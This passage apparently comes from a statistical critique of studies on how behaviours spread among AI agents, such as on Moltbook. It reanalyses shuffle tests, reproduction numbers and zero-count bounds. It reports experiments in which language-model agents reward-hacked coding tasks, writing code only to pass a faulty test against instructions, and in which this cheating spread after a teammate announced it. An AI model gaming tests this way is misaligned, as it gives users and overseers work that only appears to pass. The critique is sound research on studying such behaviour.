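Zerhoudi and colleagues say only that the timing of the risky mentions could have arisen by chance. Their paper does not define the clustering score, although their code is public. Publishing the real score, the range of shuffled scores and the number of ties would show which explanation is right.

### How much clustering the test could have detected

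The risky category is the smallest, but 3,800 agents is still a large group. Its null result should be blamed on a lack of data only if a power calculation shows that the study had low power.

We can roughly estimate how often the test would have detected clustering as strong as in the other two categories. The estimate depends on how z grows with the number of agents. z grows with the square root of that number if the score behaves like an average over agents, but it may grow in direct proportion if the score counts pairs of nearby mentions.

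| Strength of clustering | Power if z grows with the square root | Power if z grows in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| As in dual-use capabilities | over 99% | 83% |
| As in benign capabilities | 43% | 22% |

The test would probably have detected clustering as strong as in the dual-use category, but it could easily have missed clustering as strong as in the benign one. The test's power may be overestimated in both cases. In the whole dataset, 32.9% of posts were duplicates with the same title and body, so some operators may have been running many similar agents, which would reduce the effective sample size.

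Low power also can't explain a p-value of 0.993. When a real effect is too weak to detect reliably, p-values are often above 0.05, but they still tend to be lower than they would be without one, so weak clustering would make a value as high as 0.993 less likely.

Independent evidence suggests that shuffle tests miss real influence. In *Detecting Social Influence in Event Cascades by Comparing Discriminative Rankers*, Soni, Ramirez and Eisenstein (2018) simulated events spreading through a real Twitter network, with 5,000 events per simulation. The shuffle test rarely raised false alarms, but it had the lowest power of the three methods they compared. They attribute this to the test using only each user's first event and ignoring the time between events. The Flickr result is therefore weaker evidence against influence than it first appears.

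### Comparing the categories directly

One category's result was significant and another's was not, but this doesn't show that the two differ. Gelman and Stern (2006) made this point in *The Difference Between "Significant" and "Not Significant" is not Itself Statistically Significant*. A later blog post, *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), gives an example. Suppose two identical experiments have p-values of 0.2 and 0.005. Their z values are 1.28 and 2.81, a difference of 1.53. The standard error of that difference is √2, so its z value is only 1.53/√2 = 1.08, which gives a p-value of about 0.28.

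The same problem comes up when researchers compare AI models. In one condition of Ozer and colleagues' experiment, a scripted teammate announced that it had cheated on its coding task. Cheating rose from 78.3% to 98.3% among DeepSeek agents and from 78.3% to 90.0% among Qwen agents. By our calculation, only the first increase is statistically significant. But the two increases differ by 8.3 percentage points, with a standard error of about 8.6, so the data don't show that DeepSeek was more easily influenced than Qwen.

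The Moltbook comparison depends on what the p-value of 0.993 means. We again assume that precision improves with the square root of the number of agents. We also treat the categories as independent, although some agents mentioned capabilities from more than one category.

- If ties explain the p-value and the risky category had no unusual clustering in either direction, it differs from the benign one by about 1.3 standard errors (p = 0.2).
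- If the risky mentions really were more evenly spaced than chance, the difference is about 3.4 standard errors (p below 0.001).

The dual-use and risky categories probably differ in either case, by more than four standard errors.

A proper comparison would calculate excess clustering separately for each capability, on a scale that doesn't depend on the amount of data. Researchers could then shuffle the labels "benign" and "risky" among those 36 capabilities and see how often a difference as large as the observed one appears. Shuffling timestamps would not test whether the two categories cluster equally, because it removes the clustering from both. Results for each capability would also show whether one or two popular topics produced a whole category's result.

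### Spread over minutes and over days

*Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha, 2026) reports another null result from Moltbook, this one about mood. The researchers used software to label almost 2.9 million posts and 1.5 million comments as negative, neutral or positive. They tested whether the average mood of one day's posts predicted the mood of the next day's comments better than that of the same day's comments. The correlation was 0.540 for the next day and 0.550 for the same day, and a permutation test gave p = 0.581.

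This null result means only that the study did not find a stronger correlation after a day's delay. Mood may still carry over, since the next-day correlation of 0.540 is substantial. Although the study covers millions of posts, it compares daily averages, and the published statistics imply only about 94 days of data.

Within conversations, the same study found that 29.7% of replies to negative posts and comments were negative, compared with 19.6% after the researchers shuffled the reply labels. *MoltNet* (2026) found that early hostile posts increased conflict later in the same thread. Agents could therefore influence one another within a conversation even if daily averages show no effect.

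Shuffling data can test only for patterns that the shuffle could disrupt. Ben chaabane and colleagues also shuffled the days of the comments, and the share of negative replies to negative content stayed at exactly 29.67%. That share could not have changed, because each reply remained attached to the post or comment it answered.

### A reproduction number that cannot fall below 1

Zerhoudi and colleagues also make a positive claim, that mentions of all three kinds of capability spread and resist suppression. It relies on the basic reproduction number, R₀, which in epidemiology is the average number of new cases that one case causes when everyone else is susceptible. If R₀ is below 1, an outbreak dies out. They estimate it as:

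R₀ = 1 / (1 − f)

Here f is the share of agents who mentioned a capability of the given kind during the 12 days, out of the 18,350 who mentioned any of the 47 capabilities. The results are 3.53 for dual-use capabilities, 2.33 for benign ones and 1.26 for risky ones. The risky result implies that f is 0.206 for that category, or about 3,800 agents.

The formula belongs to the susceptible-infected-susceptible (SIS) model, in which people can recover and catch a disease again. As *Estimation of the force of infection and infectious period of skin sores* explains, the formula applies to a disease that has settled at a steady level, and f is the share of people infected at that time. Zerhoudi and colleagues instead use the share of agents that have ever mentioned a capability. That share can only grow as a study of the same agents continues, so a longer study would give a higher R₀ even if nothing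 about the spread had changed.

They acknowledge that the formula gives a value above 1 whenever anyone mentions a capability, and argue that the size of R₀ is what matters, but the size doesn't show spread either. *Infectious Disease Modeling of Social Contagion in Networks* extends the SIS model to include people who take up a behavior spontaneously. Suppose that each day, 1% of the agents who aren't discussing exploits start spontaneously, 9% of those who are discussing them stop, and no agent influences another. The share discussing exploits settles at 10%, and the formula gives an R₀ of 1.11 even though the true value is zero.

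As a check, the researchers measured how fast the mentions grew and found that they doubled every 11.5 to 13 hours. But the site was new, so mentions of almost anything would have grown. Because the doubling times are so similar, the reproduction numbers of 1.26 for risky capabilities and 3.53 for dual-use ones can both be right only if a mention of a dual-use capability typically takes several times longer to prompt another than a mention of a risky one does.

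The claim about suppression has a more serious problem. Zerhoudi and colleagues say that cutting transmission by some fraction cuts R₀ by the same fraction. A 30% cut should therefore lower the dual-use value from 3.53 to 2.47, but the paper gives 2.01. The formula gives that value if we cut f by 30% instead, from 0.717 to 0.502.

The strongest scenario in the paper combines a 70% cut in transmission with faster recovery. The last two columns are our own arithmetic.

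| Category | Original R₀ | Published R₀, strongest scenario | Stated rule, 70% cut alone | Formula with f multiplied by 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-use | 3.53 | 1.12 | 1.06 | 1.12 |
| Benign | 2.33 | 1.09 | 0.70 | 1.09 |
| Risky | 1.26 | 1.03 | 0.38 | 1.03 |

The published values match the last column exactly. A calculation that shrinks f cannot bring R₀ below 1, however strong the intervention, so it could not have shown that suppression works. Under the paper's stated rule, a cut of about 21% would bring R₀ for the risky category below 1. That figure is no more reliable than the R₀ it starts from, but it reverses the paper's conclusion.

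### Experiments that control what agents see

Observational data can't fully separate spread from independent behavior. *Ruling out latent homophily in social networks* cites a proof that homophily based on unmeasured traits is indistinguishable from influence. On Moltbook, agents with similar private instructions might raise the same subjects without reading one another's posts. Two experiments from November 2026 largely avoided this problem by controlling what agents saw.

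Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. When working alone, 7% of agents cheated this way. When agents could see a record of their teammates' work, a single cheat labeled "accepted" in that record raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86%.

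Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater. Each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbors. On the first problem, 11% of agents cheated in the round after the planted cheat, and 30% did so three rounds later in networks where honest agents posted no warnings. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

The gap between 44% and 2% is much better evidence of spread than a cluster of timestamps, but it doesn't measure the effect of a randomly assigned neighbor, because only the first cheater was planted. After that, two neighbors that both cheated might have influenced each other in earlier rounds. The experiments that assigned each agent a record give a cleaner estimate of the effect of seeing a cheat.

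Ozer and colleagues put 1,260 agents in teams of three that all ran the same model. A scripted fourth teammate announced that it had cheated, announced that it had honestly reported a faulty test, or stayed silent. The table compares teams whose scripted teammate stayed silent with teams whose scripted teammate said it had cheated.

| Model | Cheated, silent teammate | Cheated, cheating teammate | Read the teammate's message |
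|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 95.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 91.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78.3% | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 98.3% | 95.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 87.5% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 78.3% | 90.0% | 85.0% |

(The last column also includes agents whose teammate was honest.)

Five of the seven models showed no increase in cheating, but for different reasons. Nearly all the Claude agents read their teammate's message and still didn't cheat, which is evidence of resistance. Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol cheated every time even when their teammate was silent, so the message could not have increased their cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol also never read the message. Most Kimi agents had written code to pass the faulty test before the message arrived.

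The average over all the models rose only from 62.9% to 66.2%, even though DeepSeek's rate rose by 20 points. Pooled odds ratios can instead overstate how widespread an effect is, because models that always or never cheat contribute almost nothing to them. In one pooled analysis, Vaid planned to drop any comparison with no cheating in either condition. A large pooled effect therefore describes the models that can be influenced and gives little information about how many can't be.

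### Zero counts in connected agents

Vaid recorded no cheating in 3,055 observations on the second problem, but counted each agent once per round. The published totals imply that the observations come from about 764 agents in four networks. Treating the observations as independent gives an upper bound of about 0.1% on the cheating rate, which is too low because there were far fewer independent trials.

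| What counts as one trial | Trials without cheating | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| One agent in one round | 3,055 | 0.1% |
| One agent | 764 | 0.4% |
| One agent next to the planted cheater | at most 24 | 12% or more |
| One whole network | 4 | 53% |

The third row matters most for judging spread. In each network, only the planted cheater cheated, so only its six neighbors could have seen and copied a cheat. The last row is instead about how often any cheating would appear in a new network of this kind.

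All 24 exposed agents stayed honest, which would happen far less than 1% of the time if each had a 44% chance of cheating. Agents therefore probably copy cheats less often on this problem than on the first one. But a result from one problem can't show how common such problems are.

Agents in a network are not independent, because one agent's behavior becomes part of what the next one sees. A chance event early on can affect hundreds of later results, and adding more agents to the same network doesn't remove that risk. In Vaid's study, cheating reached 34% in networks with random links and 26% in networks where neighbors shared neighbors. By our reading of the counts, there were only two networks of each kind, and Vaid acknowledges that the design had little power to detect a difference. Ozer and colleagues accounted for the dependence between agents by resampling whole teams when they calculated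 their confidence intervals.

Vaid's other zero counts are easier to interpret. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. The upper bound on its cheating rate is 3.5% if the cases were independent, or about 19% if repeated attempts at the same 14 problems always gave the same result. Other models cheated often under the same conditions, so the experiment could detect cheating.

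In another experiment, none of 155 agents in teams of seven cheated when the record of teammates' work was empty. But in an earlier experiment, where the instructions also said that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 133 of 408 agents running the same model cheated with an empty record. The upper bound of 1.9% calculated from the 155 agents would have greatly underestimated the 33% rate in that earlier experiment.

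### Exposure, adoption and harm

For a behavior to spread, an agent has to encounter it (exposure) and then do it (adoption). The result may or may not cause damage (harm). A null result at one of these stages is only weak evidence about the others.

Zerhoudi and colleagues measured mentions, and they acknowledge that they can't tell whether an agent could carry out what it mentioned. They argue that agents must be exposed to a capability before they can adopt it, so the speed of exposure limits how fast the capability can spread. This limit is unsafe to rely on, because in one of Vaid's experiments a third of agents cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Models learn about cheating and software exploits during training, so even convincing evidence that agents on Moltbook don't pass on risky ideas would not show that the agents lack those ideas.

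A study can't show whether agents would adopt a behavior if they were never exposed to it. In a pilot, Ozer and colleagues found that none of 36 Claude and GPT agents had read the scripted message, because the notice reached them after they had decided to submit their work. If the researchers hadn't checked, they could have mistaken this for resistance. After they changed the timing, most Claude agents read the message.

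A null result on adoption is useful if the researchers have confirmed exposure, as with Claude Opus 5.5, but it applies only to the kind of exposure they tested. Ozer and colleagues also found no clear evidence of influence among the three ordinary agents in each team, but few agents had posted anything that could influence the others. Among DeepSeek agents in teams where another agent had posted, 30 of the 46 who read a post cheated, compared with 15 of the 25 who didn't read one. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a cheating rate about 18 points lower among readers to one 29 points higher, so the data are compatible with strong influence in either direction.

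Results from studies of people may not carry over to AI agents either. In *The amplifier effect of artificial agents in social contagion*, Feng, Hitz and colleagues (2025) ran two choice experiments with five language models and found that AI agents needed less social encouragement than people to adopt something. In their simulations, replacing even a modest share of the people in a network with AI agents increased total adoption. An idea that failed to spread among people could therefore spread in a mixed network.

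Adoption may also fade. Vaid gave some agents a second problem with an empty record. The cheating rate was 70% among agents whose first problem had come with an accepted cheat, and 32% among those whose first problem had also come with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Vaid says the difference largely disappeared, but with 168 agents in each group, the 95% confidence interval includes an increase of about 17 points.

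Harm is the hardest stage to observe. Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, found that 18.4% of 39,026 posts contained language that might prompt another agent to act. Their word list included ordinary words like "use" and "should", so many of these posts were probably harmless. They had no data on whether any agent followed the instructions. Their study recorded no harm, but it therefore can't put an upper limit on how often harm occurred.
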